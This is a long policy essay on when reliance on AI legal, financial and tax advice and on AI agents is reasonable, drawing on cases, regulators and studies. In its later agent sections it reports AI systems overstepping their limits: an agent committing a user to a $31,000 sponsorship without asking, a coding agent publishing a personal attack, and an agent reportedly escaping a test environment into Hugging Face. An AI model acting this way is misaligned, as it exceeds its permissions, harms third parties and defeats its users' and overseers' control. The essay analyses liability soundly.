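Firms cannot solve the problem only by telling people to check. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, describes a firm in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* that had told its lawyers in writing to verify AI output themselves, yet one of them still filed invented material. Restrepo and colleagues warn that a run of correct paragraphs makes a lawyer less likely to check the next one. Their mathematical model of how fabrication starts proves little about real products, because it heavily simplifies one part of a language model and uses numbers chosen for illustration. But their advice to check every citation does not depend on that model.

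### People who have no lawyer

Many people now write court documents with AI. Williams cites a sample of 1,600 federal civil complaints in which the share containing text flagged as AI-generated rose from about 1% in 2023 to about 18% in 2026. Kalish reports a similar share for filings by people without lawyers, who brought half of all new federal appeals in 2025. Detection software misses some AI-generated text and flags some human writing, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the increase is large.

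People who represent themselves in court have to meet much the same standard as lawyers. Since June 2026, New York judges have been able to adopt a rule under which anyone who signs an AI-assisted filing certifies that they have reviewed it carefully and that it contains no invented cases. A Missouri appeal court fined an unrepresented litigant $10,000 over invented cases, and a federal court in Michigan fined another litigant $2,900. Other judges are more lenient. In January 2026 a federal appeals court in Chicago declined to penalise an unrepresented man suspected of citing invented cases, but reminded litigants that "Accuracy and honesty matter".

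How much checking courts can reasonably expect depends on the type of mistake. Williams distinguishes between errors in a document, such as an invented case, and omissions, such as failing to mention a recent decision that defeats the argument. Anyone with internet access can often find out whether a case exists. The user would have to repeat the research to find an omission, and someone without legal training would not know where to begin or have a colleague to ask. It therefore seems fair to expect unrepresented people to look up their citations, but not to notice that the assistant has missed a controlling case.

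The other side in a legal dispute may also obtain what a user tells the chatbot, which few users would think of without a warning. Stanford Law School describes two American decisions from 10 February 2026. In *United States v. Heppner*, a judge held that a defendant's documents from the consumer version of Claude were not confidential, partly because his lawyer had not directed him to use it. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a judge protected the ChatGPT materials of a woman who was representing herself. Dela Torre still had a lawyer when she uploaded his letter, so under *Heppner* she may have given up its confidentiality.

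### Which advice people would follow

*Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Seabrooke and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments with 288 people on whether the public prefers legal advice from lawyers. In the first, participants read advice written by lawyers and by a language model, and rated how willing they would be to act on it. Those who did not know the source were more willing to act on the model's advice, while those who knew it were about equally willing to act on either. The second experiment confirmed the result for people who did not know the source.

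In the third, people tried to identify which advice came from the model. They averaged 0.59 on a scale where guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect performance 1. This is slightly better than chance, but it would not protect many of them from a bad answer. The model's advice used more complex language, which may have made it seem more expert.

Participants only said what they would do, and none had a real case at stake. The results do show that an AI company should expect people to act on its legal answers, but not that acting on them is reasonable, because participants may have preferred the style of the answers and had little means of judging the law.

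### Evidence about how the tools fail

Williams, who works for a New York appeal court, argues that nobody can rely on a legal AI tool appropriately without knowing how often it fails, how serious the failures are, and how easily users can detect them. He defines appropriate reliance as accepting output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Researchers could measure how often users do each with a particular tool and task. He finds that New York's rules instead prescribe training, checklists and human review, and direct legal aid offices to track their own error rates.

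Existing studies mostly measure how often AI tools fail. In one, general-purpose models answered 58% to 82% of case-law questions incorrectly. In another, commercial research tools for lawyers gave incorrect or unsupported answers 17% to 33% of the time. Both studies tested systems that companies have since replaced, so their results are weak evidence of today's error rates. A public database lists more than 2,290 incidents of AI hallucination in legal cases, but it can't be used to calculate an error rate because nobody knows how many filings contained no hallucinations.

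How often users catch a legal tool's errors matters as much as how often the tool makes them. Suppose a tool cites a non-existent case in 30 of every 1,000 drafts and overlooks a deadline in 5. A lawyer who looks up every citation and keeps her own calendar catches 29 of the invented cases and 4 of the missed deadlines, so 2 errors remain. An unrepresented user catches 15 of the invented cases and none of the missed deadlines, so 20 remain. The 5 missed deadlines are probably the worst of these, because they can end the claim, whereas an invented case may lead to a fine.

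The same tool would therefore need stronger safeguards when a company offers it to the public. Williams wants shared tests for each legal task, which researchers would update as the tools and the law change. His proposals would give regulators much of the evidence they need for reliance tiers. Researchers would also have to test the tools with people without legal training, and Williams found no research on whether they can judge the quality of AI legal writing.

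### Access to justice and its costs

The strongest reason for letting assistants give personal legal advice is that many people can't get it anywhere else. Williams cites a finding that low-income Americans get inadequate or no help with 92% of their civil legal problems. A tenant with five days to answer an eviction claim needs to know which form to file, where to send it and whether she has a defence. An assistant that offered only general information about housing law would leave her to work this out alone.

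*Nippon Life* is a poor test of this argument because Dela Torre had a lawyer, who had correctly told her that the case was over. Stanford Law School nonetheless calls her unrepresented in practical terms, and sees some irony in a large insurer suing because she used the only legal resource she could reach. If the court granted the ban that Nippon wants, it would most affect Illinois residents who have no lawyer.

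AI drafting also creates work for opponents and courts. Writing a motion used to take enough time or money to discourage people from filing dozens. With AI, it takes almost no time or money, but the opponent still has to pay a lawyer to answer the motion and a judge still has to read it. Some judges report that AI has made unrepresented people's filings better organised without improving the arguments. Better organisation still helps a judge who would otherwise have to work out what a person was asking for.

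Courts can deal with the worst abuse by fining a litigant or requiring permission for further filings. These measures stop one person without taking the assistant away from everyone else, so OpenAI is right that the judge in Dela Torre's cases had an important role. But they come after the opponent has paid to respond. It would also help if assistants were more willing to tell users they have no case, though *Togstad* shows how much harm that answer can do when it is wrong. An assistant should give it only with the reason, the deadline and a suggestion of where to get a second opinion.

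Courts can also offer their own assistants. Pierga reports that a federal court in New York has a chatbot that guides people through its procedures, and that Alaska's courts have worked with a technology company on another. A court knows its own forms and deadlines, so its chatbot should make fewer mistakes about them. But the chatbot cannot easily advise people on how to beat their opponents, because the court has to remain neutral.

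### Three legal products on the reliance tiers

| Product | Tier | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A research tool for lawyers that links each statement to its source | 2 | Lawyers can read the sources and have a professional duty to do so. |
| A service that fills in legal forms | 2 if it only copies the user's answers, 3 if it chooses the form or promises that the result is ready to file | Users can check their own names and dates, but usually not whether they have the right form. |
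| A general-purpose chatbot | 1 to 4, depending on the question | It explains what a settlement is and also tells people without lawyers whether to accept one. |

The research tool would move to tier 3 if its maker promised that lawyers need not check the citations. Lawyers would still have to answer to the court, but the maker should have to show that its promise was true.

American courts have long drawn a similar line for form-filling. In *Florida Bar v. Brumbaugh* (1978), the Florida Supreme Court let a secretary sell legal forms and type in what customers had written, but not advise them on which forms to use or how to complete them. Software that asks even one question about the user's circumstances can cross that line. Advertising also matters. DoNotPay sold its service as "the world's first robot lawyer", and the US Federal Trade Commission accused it of never testing whether the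 output matched a human lawyer's. The company agreed to pay $193,000. A tier 3 duty would have required it to run those tests before selling the service.

Dela Torre moved between tiers while using a general-purpose chatbot. When she uploaded her lawyer's letter, she was in tier 2, because a qualified person could check what ChatGPT wrote. After she fired her lawyers, she was much closer to tier 4, and if the complaint is accurate, ChatGPT helped move her there. An assistant should therefore have a duty not to talk users out of their last reliable source of advice unless it has good grounds and can direct them to another.

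## Financial and tax assistants

A newspaper can recommend a share to all its readers without a financial licence, but someone who sells the same tip to one client as personal advice usually needs one. Regulators have therefore long had to decide when a remark about money becomes advice that people can expect to trust. Several of their tests draw nearly the same line as reasonable reliance, and American tax courts explicitly consider whether reliance was reasonable.

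### Newsletters and personal advice

In the US, the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 generally requires anyone in the business of giving paid advice about securities, such as shares and bonds, to register. It exempts genuine newspapers and financial publications "of general and regular circulation". The leading case on this exemption is *Lowe v. SEC* (1985).

First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Lowe v. Securities and Exchange Commission* describes how the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) revoked the registration of Christopher Lowe's advisory firm because of his criminal convictions. Lowe kept publishing newsletters that recommended particular shares, and the SEC asked the courts to stop him. The US Supreme Court held that the newsletters fell within the exemption, so Lowe was not an investment adviser under the Act and did not have to register.

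The court read the exemption as covering only impersonal advice, meaning advice that isn't fitted to any reader's own finances. The publication must offer disinterested commentary, not promotion that a company has paid for, and it must appear regularly for general readers rather than whenever there is something to sell. Lowe kept the exemption despite his convictions because the Act bases it on the kind of publication, not on who publishes it.

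An assistant that tells a user which funds to sell gives personalized advice, and it writes each answer on request. Its provider would probably have to argue instead that selling a general-purpose assistant does not put it in the business of advising on securities. That argument is stronger for a chatbot that mostly drafts emails than for one advertised to investors.

### The American pension test

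US law holds some people who advise on retirement savings to a fiduciary's duty of loyalty. In 1975 the Labor Department issued a five-part test for identifying them. A paid adviser is a fiduciary only if he or she:

- gives advice on the value of investments, or recommends buying or selling them;
- does so regularly;
- has a mutual agreement or understanding with the client;
- understands with the client that the advice will be a primary basis for investment decisions;
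- understands with the client that the advice will be individualised.

As Groom Law Group notes, an adviser has to meet every element of the test. The words "primary basis" refer to what the two sides understood, not to what a saver could sensibly believe, so they do not create a test of reasonable reliance. A firm could therefore write in its terms that its advice would not be a primary basis for any decision. The test also tends to miss advice on the biggest decision many savers make, whether to move their money out of an employer's plan when they leave a job. Savers usually take that advice only once, and the test requires advice to be regular.

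In 2024 the Labor Department replaced the test with one much closer to reasonable reliance. The new test depended mainly on whether a reasonable investor would think that a professional's recommendation reflected the investor's own needs and could be relied on as being in the investor's best interest. A written disclaimer would not count if it contradicted the firm's marketing or its dealings with the client. Bloomberg Government's *Trump DOL Restores Prior 401(k) Test After Biden Rule Axed* (2026) reports that the rule would have covered one-time moves out of a 401(k), the usual American workplace retirement plan.

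The rule never took effect. Two federal courts in Texas set it aside, and in March 2026 the US Department of Labor removed it and restored the 1975 test. IFEBP's *DOL Vacates 2024 Definition of an Investment Advice Fiduciary* (2026) gives 20 April as the effective date of this change. According to FuturePlan, the department also regards its 2020 interpretation of advice on such moves as void. That interpretation allowed a first recommendation to count as regular if it began a continuing relationship.

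### Personal recommendations and targeted support

European law uses the concept of a personal recommendation, which the UK kept after leaving the EU. A firm makes one when it recommends that an investor buy, sell or hold a particular investment, and either presents the recommendation as suitable for that investor or bases it on their circumstances. A recommendation issued only to the public does not count.

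A firm can meet the definition by presenting an investment as suitable, even if it never looked at the client's finances. This makes disclaimers less useful than under the 1975 test. If an assistant writes that a fund would suit someone on the user's salary, adding that this is not advice does not change the fact that it presented the fund as suitable.

The UK applies this definition mostly to authorised firms. For unauthorised businesses, it keeps an older, wider test that covers advice on the merits of buying or selling a particular investment, even if the advice isn't personal. The test has exceptions, including one for newspapers.

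Many firms avoid making personal recommendations because doing so brings a duty to assess whether the investment is suitable. Only about 9% of UK adults took regulated financial advice in the year to May 2024, according to a survey by the FCA, the UK's financial regulator. Targeted support, a new regime that began on 6 April 2026, is meant to help the rest. It allows authorised firms to make suggestions designed for groups of customers with common characteristics, according to Freshfields. For example, a pension company might suggest a lower rate of withdrawal to all customers in their sixties who are likely to run out of money, without assessing each one.

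The UK government created a separate regulated activity for such suggestions because it recognised that they would meet the definition of a personal recommendation. According to Investment International (2025), the firm needs reasonable grounds to think that the support will leave the customer better off than no support would. The regime could suit an assistant that matches each user to a suggestion the firm has already tested, but a chatbot that keeps asking questions and adjusting its answer would soon be giving individual advice.

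### When reliance excuses a tax penalty

An American who underpays tax through carelessness normally owes a penalty of 20% of the shortfall. The penalty does not apply if the taxpayer acted in good faith and had reasonable cause, which can include following professional advice. Someone who underpays by $10,000 because they followed such advice still owes the $10,000 and interest, but can avoid the $2,000 penalty.

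The usual test comes from US Tax Court's *Neonatology Assocs., P.A. v. Comm'r of Internal Revenue* (2000). The taxpayer has to prove all three elements, which the US Tax Court (2013) quoted again in a later case:

- the adviser was a competent professional with enough expertise to justify reliance;
- the taxpayer gave the adviser the necessary and accurate information;
- the taxpayer actually relied on the adviser's judgement in good faith.

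In *Neonatology*, medical practices had paid into employee benefit plans and deducted the payments as business expenses. Judge Greenberg, writing for the appeal court, upheld the finding that payments beyond the cost of ordinary life insurance were taxable income for the doctors and their spouses. The taxpayers could not avoid penalties by claiming they had relied on the insurance agents who sold them the plans, because the agents were not tax professionals and profited from the sale.

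Payment alone does not disqualify an adviser. Syfert's *106 LTD., David Palmlund, Tax Matters Partner v. Comm'r* notes that the Tax Court, in *106 Ltd. v. Commissioner* (2011), warned against treating a lawyer as a promoter merely because he helps arrange a deal. Federal Tax Procedure (2026) describes a recent case in which the Tax Court excused a couple who had relied on alliantgroup, a large firm that advises on research tax credits.

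Freeman Law's *IRS Tax Penalties and the Tax Professional Reliance Defense* explains that even taxpayers with good advice have to read their return and catch obvious mistakes. In *United States v. Boyle* (1985), an executor left an estate's tax return to his lawyer, who filed it three months late. The US Supreme Court upheld the penalty because looking up a deadline takes no training. Ease of checking therefore matters in tax law much as it did in *Steel v NRAM*, where the bank could have opened its own file. The Tax Adviser reports that courts have reached varying conclusions about how much to expect of experienced taxpayers.

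### Tax software and chatbots

Taxpayers who blame software for their errors usually still have to pay the penalty. In *Bunney v. Commissioner* (2000), the Tax Court remarked that tax software "is only as good as the information one inputs into it". In *Lam v. Commissioner* (2010), the court upheld a penalty against a couple who blamed their misuse of TurboTax and compared themselves with Timothy Geithner, then US Treasury secretary, who had also made mistakes with it. But in *Olsen v. Commissioner* (2011), the court excused from the penalty a man who had used tax software carefully and made an isolated mistake in copying figures from an unfamiliar form.

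These cases mostly concern people who entered the wrong information, but a chatbot can also draw the wrong legal conclusion from correct information, for example that a user can deduct the cost of a home office. This looks more like professional advice, but the taxpayer would struggle to meet the first part of the *Neonatology* test, because a chatbot is not a competent professional in the ordinary sense. Treasury regulations also define advice as the analysis or conclusion of "a person", which raises the same difficulty as in a claim for negligent misstatement.

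No court appears to have decided whether relying on a chatbot can excuse a tax penalty. Wood LLP, citing the US tax authority's Taxpayer Advocate Service, which helps taxpayers, distinguishes professional advice from AI advice that no tax professional has vetted. The closest judgments concern invented citations. Journal of Accountancy reports that in *Clinco* (2026) Judge Mark Holmes wrote that such citations can make a case collapse. In the British case *Harber v HMRC* (2023), a woman without a lawyer contested a penalty by citing nine decisions that an AI system had apparently made up. Neither taxpayer asked to be excused for following a chatbot's tax advice.

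A court could reasonably excuse someone who asked a chatbot a clear question, gave it all the facts and checked the answer against official guidance that was hard to understand. The main reason would be the careful checking, though, and the same person might have a good excuse without the chatbot.

### How good the advice is, and who follows it

Language models can produce sensible portfolios when given a proper description of the investor. In a 2025 working paper, Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues asked 32 models to recommend investments for 64 invented investors who differed in their attitudes to risk and other characteristics. The portfolios generally suited the investors, and their past performance was similar to that of professionally managed benchmarks. Some portfolios favoured companies from the investor's own country, a common bias among human investors.

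Models do worse when the user's question contains a mistake. In 2025, the UK consumer organisation Which? put 40 questions on money, law and other everyday subjects to six AI tools. One question was how to invest a £25,000 annual ISA allowance, although the limit for these tax-free accounts was £20,000. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot missed the error, so a user who followed their answers could have broken the rules. Developers have since released better models, which may well catch this error.

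Savers may not notice when an AI's financial advice is poor. Takayanagi and colleagues (2025) had 64 people discuss investments with AI advisers in a laboratory, without investing their own savings. An adviser that misidentified a participant's preferences could steer them towards unsuitable investments. Participants trusted an adviser with an outgoing personality more and were more satisfied with it, although its advice was worse.

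In July 2026, the FCA surveyed 666 UK adults aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or were considering them. International Adviser's *Young investors placing too much trust in AI, FCA says* reports that 38% said they were happy to make an investment decision based solely on AI output. The survey also found that 44% wrongly thought AI-generated financial information was regulated, and 32% expected compensation if the advice turned out badly.

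Yet 86% knew they should check the sources an AI tool cites, so at least 24% knew this and were still happy to decide on AI output alone. Some of them may have counted checking the sources as part of using the tool, but the overlap suggests that reminding people to check will not be enough.

Older people are also confused about their rights. EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026) describes an April survey that gave 5,026 users of financial services a scenario about investment advice from a general-purpose AI tool. Only 40% knew that there was no formal route to redress. About 26% of people trust such tools for financial advice, according to JURIST's *UK financial regulator publishes landmark AI review*.

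### What regulators say about general chatbots

In the FCA's view, people who use a general-purpose chatbot are not receiving regulated advice, so they cannot take a complaint to the Financial Ombudsman or claim from the industry's compensation scheme.

Fatchett, in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, argues that this conclusion "deserves serious scrutiny". The UK's wider test for unauthorised businesses partly supports him, since a chatbot that tells a user to sell a named fund seems to be advising on the merits of selling it. The FCA can reply that nobody set up the chatbot to give such advice, although many people predictably use it that way.

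The FCA's own review by Sheldon Mills, published in July, was more open to change. Mills thinks a chatbot's continuous, adaptive recommendations may start to look like regulated advice (Insurance Journal, 2026). He recommended that the FCA examine general-purpose models within three to six months. Slaughter and May say the FCA could then amend its guidance, ask the government to change the law, or leave things as they are.

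In October Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, asked AI providers for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" (Grice, *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice*, 2026). Three days later, Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026) quoted another official calling the FCA's approach "proportionate".

American securities regulators do not appear to have drawn as explicit a line for general chatbots. In 2024 they warned investors that AI-generated information can be inaccurate or misleading. The SEC holds automated investment services to the usual duties of advisers, and that year two registered firms paid a combined $400,000 to settle charges that they had exaggerated their use of AI. Those cases were easier than one about a general chatbot would be, because the firms had already accepted that they were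 advisers.

### Four versions of a pension question

Suppose a 57-year-old woman has £80,000 in a former employer's pension scheme. She asks a general-purpose assistant whether people should move old pensions, and it explains the usual reasons for and against.

The first variant changes one fact. She says that her scheme charges 0.75% a year and that newer pensions charge 0.35%, and the assistant replies that moving would save her £320 a year and looks worthwhile. The second variant adds that the assistant names a particular pension investing in shares and bonds. The third adds that the company selling that pension pays the assistant's provider for each new customer.

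The table shows the probable result of applying the tests to each answer. For the US tests, the saver is an American with a 401(k). In the tax column, she also asks whether the move is tax-free, gets a wrong answer and underpays her tax.

| Version | *Lowe* | 1975 pension test | UK personal recommendation | Tax-penalty excuse | Reliance tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General question | Impersonal | Not met | No | Unlikely | 1 |
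| Her own figures | Personal, but perhaps not about securities | Not met: one conversation is not regular advice | Probably not: no product to buy | Unlikely | 2 |
| A named pension | Personal advice about securities | Still not regular | Yes on its wording, though the FCA excludes general chatbots | Unlikely | 3 if the provider invites her to act, 4 if she also cannot check |
| The seller pays | As above, and the payment would count against even a newsletter | Payment is present, but the advice is still not regular | Yes on its wording | Unlikely, and the conflict counts against her | No change |

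The second version may be the most dangerous relative to how the law treats it. Suppose her old scheme guarantees an income of £8,000 a year from her £80,000 when she retires, while the open market would pay £5,600. By moving to save £320 a year now, she would give up £2,400 a year for life. The assistant would have caused this loss without naming a product, because it never asked about guarantees. Tier 2 would require it to ask, whereas the UK definition applies only once the advice concerns a particular investment.

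The last row shows a weakness in the reliance line. If the provider discloses the payment, a sensible user has less reason to trust the recommendation. On a strict reading, that makes her reliance less reasonable, so the provider's duties would shrink as its incentive to mislead her grows.

### Paying the adviser

Disclosure may not make users cautious enough. In a 2005 experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were too high. Advisers who had to disclose this incentive exaggerated more than those who did not have to, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough.

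The UK has gone further than requiring firms to disclose conflicts of interest. Since the end of 2012 it has banned product companies from paying commission to firms that advise ordinary investors. In 2020 the FCA also banned most arrangements in which a pension adviser earned a fee only if the client moved the pension. In the US, the SEC proposed in 2023 that brokers and advisers eliminate or neutralise conflicts of interest in the software they use with investors, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

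A company that sells advertising or takes commission could build its interests into an assistant without having it say anything false, for example by having it mention one pension before a cheaper one. The user would see a helpful answer but not the company's influence on it. Lawmakers should therefore apply the rule on payments at every reliance tier, including to general information.

### What lasted, and what firms got round

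The line in *Lowe* has lasted for forty years, partly because anyone can read a newsletter and see whether it addresses one client. The *Neonatology* test has also been stable, and taxpayers gain little from a disclaimer under it because they must prove they relied on the advice. But the test applies only after a return has turned out to be wrong, so it cannot be used to classify a product before launch.

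The 1975 pension test was the easiest to avoid, because firms could state in their own terms that the understanding it required did not exist. Disclaimers were less effective against the definition of a personal recommendation, but firms could still stay outside it by telling customers less, a problem that targeted support attempts to fix.

From 2005, US rules set demanding standards for some written tax advice. Advisers could avoid these standards by stating that clients could not use the advice as protection against penalties. Many put the statement at the foot of every email, including emails that had nothing to do with tax. The tax authority abolished the rules in 2014, partly because the disclaimers had become meaningless. The consistent disclaimers that the FCA has requested on AI answers could become meaningless too, unless the FCA tests whether they change what users do.

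Licensing did not prevent bad advice in the British Steel pension case. About 8,000 members of the scheme moved their pensions around 2017, mostly on the advice of authorised firms. The FCA later found that the advice was unsuitable in almost half the cases it reviewed. It could establish this because the firms had to keep files, and it could order compensation because it regulated them. Users of a general chatbot are not protected by such a record-keeping requirement or by the FCA's power to order compensation.

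UK law provides one safeguard that does not depend on how anyone classifies the chatbot. If a pension includes a guarantee like the £8,000 income and is worth more than £30,000, the scheme has to check that the member has taken advice from an authorised adviser before it releases the money. The scheme therefore could not move the woman's pension until she had taken that advice, whatever the assistant had told her. She would have to pay for the advice, which is why Parliament exempted smaller pensions.

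## Where the reliance line fails for agents

The safeguard for guaranteed pensions works because the pension scheme, not the assistant, controls the last step. An AI agent can take that step itself, by filing a form or sending a payment. Its user may then lose money without ever reading a wrong answer, so a court cannot ask whether she was entitled to rely on that answer.

### One tax assistant in three versions

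Suppose an American illustrator works in the spare room of her flat and wonders whether she can deduct the cost of a home office. US law allows this only if she uses the space regularly and exclusively for business, and her room doesn't qualify because guests sleep there. If it did, she could deduct up to $1,500 under a simplified method.

The simplest version of her tax assistant explains the rule. She decides whether her room meets it and whether to make the claim. She relies only on the assistant's account of the law, which she can check against the tax authority's website.

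A more ambitious version asks about her work, recommends that she claim $1,500, and never mentions guests. She still decides whether to put the figure on her return, but she now relies on the assistant to judge whether her room qualifies. If she follows the advice, she underpays her tax by about $500 and may owe a $100 penalty.

The last version is an agent. In January she connects it to her bank account, email and tax account, and lets it use her electronic signature. It goes through her payments, claims the home office, files the return and pays the tax. It also has to report what she paid other freelancers, and it misreads a photographer's $4,000 invoice as $40,000. The photographer receives a demand for tax on money he never earned, and pays an accountant to sort it out.

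The deduction is equally wrong whether the assistant recommends it or the agent claims it. But the illustrator could have rejected a recommendation, whereas her one decision about the agent was to switch it on, relying only on a general belief that it would do her taxes properly.

American tax law already distinguishes between taking advice and handing over a task. In *Boyle*, the case about the estate's late return, the US Supreme Court accepted that taxpayers can reasonably rely on a professional's advice about what the law requires, but not that they can escape a penalty by relying on somebody else to file on time. In *Lee v. United States* (2023), a federal appeals court applied this rule to a man whose accountant had failed to file his returns electronically for three years. An illustrator whose AI agent missed the deadline would probably not escape the penalty either.

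### What goes wrong when an assistant acts

A claim for negligent misstatement requires a statement, but an agent may give its user nothing to assess until it has acted. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes how Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and accepted a sponsorship deal that would cost Heyneman about $31,000. Heyneman said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. His complaint was that the agent had committed him to a payment without asking, not that it had told him something false.

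Someone who asks a chatbot ten questions can trust nine of the answers and doubt the tenth. The illustrator, however, made one decision in January that covered hundreds of later acts, many of which she could not have predicted. A court might find that decision reasonable and still not know whether the agent should have had the power to report the photographer's income. She could have checked every step, but Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, points out that checking every output would remove much of the benefit of using an agent.

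The photographer did not rely on the agent, just as Nippon Life did not rely on ChatGPT's drafts. Yao cites a February 2026 case in which a software maintainer reported that a coding agent had published a personal attack on him after its contribution was rejected. The agent's operator had let it write a blog but reportedly did not review the post. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *AI liability enters the real world* mentions an OpenAI agent that reportedly escaped from a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Herbosch argues that developers and deployers should be liable for such harm, because people who do not know that an agent is involved cannot protect themselves against it.

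Agents can also act on each other's mistakes. Suppose another company's bookkeeping agent had misread the photographer's invoice and the tax agent had copied the figure. The tax agent would have acted on false information that no person had read or believed. In *Steel v NRAM*, the bank lost because its staff could easily have opened a file. The tax agent could have opened the invoice in less than a second, but its failure to do so would be a design fault, unrelated to whether a person's trust was reasonable.

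It may also be hard to find out who is responsible. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) explain that the technical standards for communication between agents can confirm that an agent exists and has permission to use a system, but cannot establish who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly gave it authority to act.

An agent can also act too fast for its user to intervene. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's view that a court could reduce a user's damages for failing to intervene when errors first emerged. This is fair if the errors emerge slowly, but an agent that pays 200 invoices in a minute may finish before its user has opened the first notification, leaving no time to follow even a clear warning to check.

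### Trusting somebody to do a job

A supporter of the reliance line can reply that handing over a task is also a form of reliance. Few people check every line of the tax return their accountant files. They rely on the accountant's competence, and a court can ask whether that reliance was reasonable.

English law accepted this idea in *Henderson v Merrett Syndicates* (1995). Wealthy individuals known as Names had pledged their own money to back insurance policies at Lloyd's of London, while managing agents decided which risks to insure. After heavy losses, the Names sued over careless underwriting rather than a particular piece of advice. The House of Lords held that *Hedley Byrne* applies to services as well as statements. If people entrust their affairs to someone else, a court may find that they relied on that person to use reasonable skill and care.

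This gives the illustrator a good argument about her home office. If the company sold the agent as a replacement for an accountant, she relied on it to do an accountant's job, and a competent accountant would have asked how she used the room. A regulator could also examine this kind of reliance before release by testing how well the agent prepares returns and comparing the results with the company's promises. The agent would then belong in tier 3 of the reliance ladder, or in tier 4 if its users depended on it and could not judge its work.

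The argument does not help the photographer, who had not entrusted his affairs to the agent or its provider. Courts have occasionally helped people in his position, but they had to relax the reliance requirement to do it. In *White v Jones* (1995), a man asked his solicitors to prepare a will leaving £9,000 to each of his two daughters. They delayed, and he died before they prepared it. By three votes to two, the House of Lords allowed the daughters to claim from the solicitors without showing reliance.

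Reasonable reliance does not fully explain Heyneman's case either. He trusted the agent to find him meetings, which it may have been good at, but not to decide whether to spend $31,000. An agent's competence at a task does not determine how much power it should have while doing the task, so a regulator needs a separate rule for that.

### What the UK Taskforce says about autonomous acts

Freshfields quote the Taskforce's view that a developer, a deployer or both are "highly likely" to be liable for harm caused by AI acting autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". That conclusion does not depend on whether anybody relied on the system. The Taskforce is much more cautious about chatbots, because it doubts that the developer of a general-purpose model makes a statement to users. A company could therefore face a stronger claim if its AI files a bad tax return than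 if its AI advises the user to file the same return.

The conclusion concerns only causation. If a criminal misuses an AI system, the criminal's decision may break the legal connection between the developer's carelessness and the harm. The Taskforce considered whether unexpected behaviour by the system could have the same effect. HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement on liability for AI* reports that the January 2026 draft compares such behaviour with extreme natural events, which occasionally relieve a careless defendant of liability. The Taskforce thought courts would be slow to extend this exception to AI, because there are policy reasons for holding some legal person responsible.

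A claimant who proves causation must also prove a duty of care and a breach. The photographer's accountancy bill is a purely financial loss, and the agent's provider had assumed no responsibility to him, so he might well lose under English law.

The exception for unforeseeable acts also depends on how broadly a court describes the act. Anyone could predict that a tax agent will sometimes misread an invoice, even if nobody could have predicted which one. Blycha and colleagues favour the broader description. They add that published reports of agents exceeding their instructions have made such behaviour foreseeable to companies that deploy agents. Yao explains that a California statute removes a related defence, so a company that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself there merely by arguing that the system acted autonomously.

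The Taskforce is less confident about highly autonomous systems. A&O Shearman report its concern that such systems, and groups of agents working together, can behave in unintended and unpredictable ways. The Taskforce accepts that courts may struggle to hold AI providers liable for such behaviour without developing the law further. Pinsent Masons, however, read the statement to mean that a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input.

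Giving an agent more autonomy leaves fewer human decisions to blame, but it also increases the range of acts that nobody foresaw. A developer that gave its agent almost unlimited powers might have the best argument that it could not have predicted what the agent would do. Courts could avoid this result by treating the decision to grant such powers as the careless act.

### How *Acting with AI* sorts an agent's steps

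Yao wants American courts to look at the particular step that caused the harm and ask how it fitted into the user's plan. The framework has three categories:

- **Pure tool use.** A person controls each step, as with a calculator or a search engine. The ordinary rules on defective products and warnings apply.
- **Collaborative planning.** Either the user sets a goal and the agent chooses how to reach it, or the system recommends something and the user carries it out.
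- **Autonomous drift.** The agent pursues an aim that the user never set or approved.

The assistant is roughly a tool when it only explains the home-office rule. If it recommends a claim and the illustrator makes that claim herself, she is carrying out the assistant's plan, but when the assistant files her return, it is carrying out her plan.

For users who follow a system's recommendations, Yao adapts the rules for professionals who consult other experts. A doctor who receives a radiologist's reading has a duty to cross-examine it by using independent judgement, rejecting obvious mistakes and asking about anything unclear. The doctor can do this only if the radiologist discloses any uncertainty. Developers would therefore owe users what Yao calls "epistemic metadata", including confidence estimates, sources, and warnings about unusual cases where the model had little relevant training data.

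Yao uses the invented cases in *Mata v. Avianca* to show how this would divide responsibility. If a system presented such cases as real authorities it had looked up, with no sources or warnings, its developer might be liable for negligent misrepresentation. If it labelled them as unverified and told the lawyers to check a legal database, the lawyers would bear most of the blame. This division is close to the reliance line, though it assumes the confidence estimates are accurate. A wrong answer with a high confidence score could mislead more than one with no score.

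Yao applies the rules on independent contractors to agents that carry out a user's goal. A client who hires a contractor to achieve a result, but does not control how the work is done, is generally not liable for the contractor's methods. Because the agent chose the sponsorship as a way to meet Heyneman's goal, Yao would mainly hold responsible the companies that let the agent agree to payments without a spending cap or a confirmation step. Heyneman would share the blame if he had knowingly given the agent a general power to sign contracts.

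Drift resembles what lawyers call a frolic, in which an employee abandons the job to do something for personal reasons and the employer stops being liable. Yao would likewise release the user from liability and hold the developer strictly liable for a defective design. A court would distinguish drift from a bad choice of method by checking the agent's log for a chain of steps connecting the harmful act to the user's goal. The photographer's false income report would not count as drift, because reporting payments was part of doing the illustrator's taxes.

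Yao's proposal would require an agent to describe a high-risk act and get the user's approval before doing it. An act is high-risk if it is irreversible, affects a third party, involves a significant sum or has legal consequences. The company would also have to keep records that nobody could secretly alter, and a court could hold missing records against the company.

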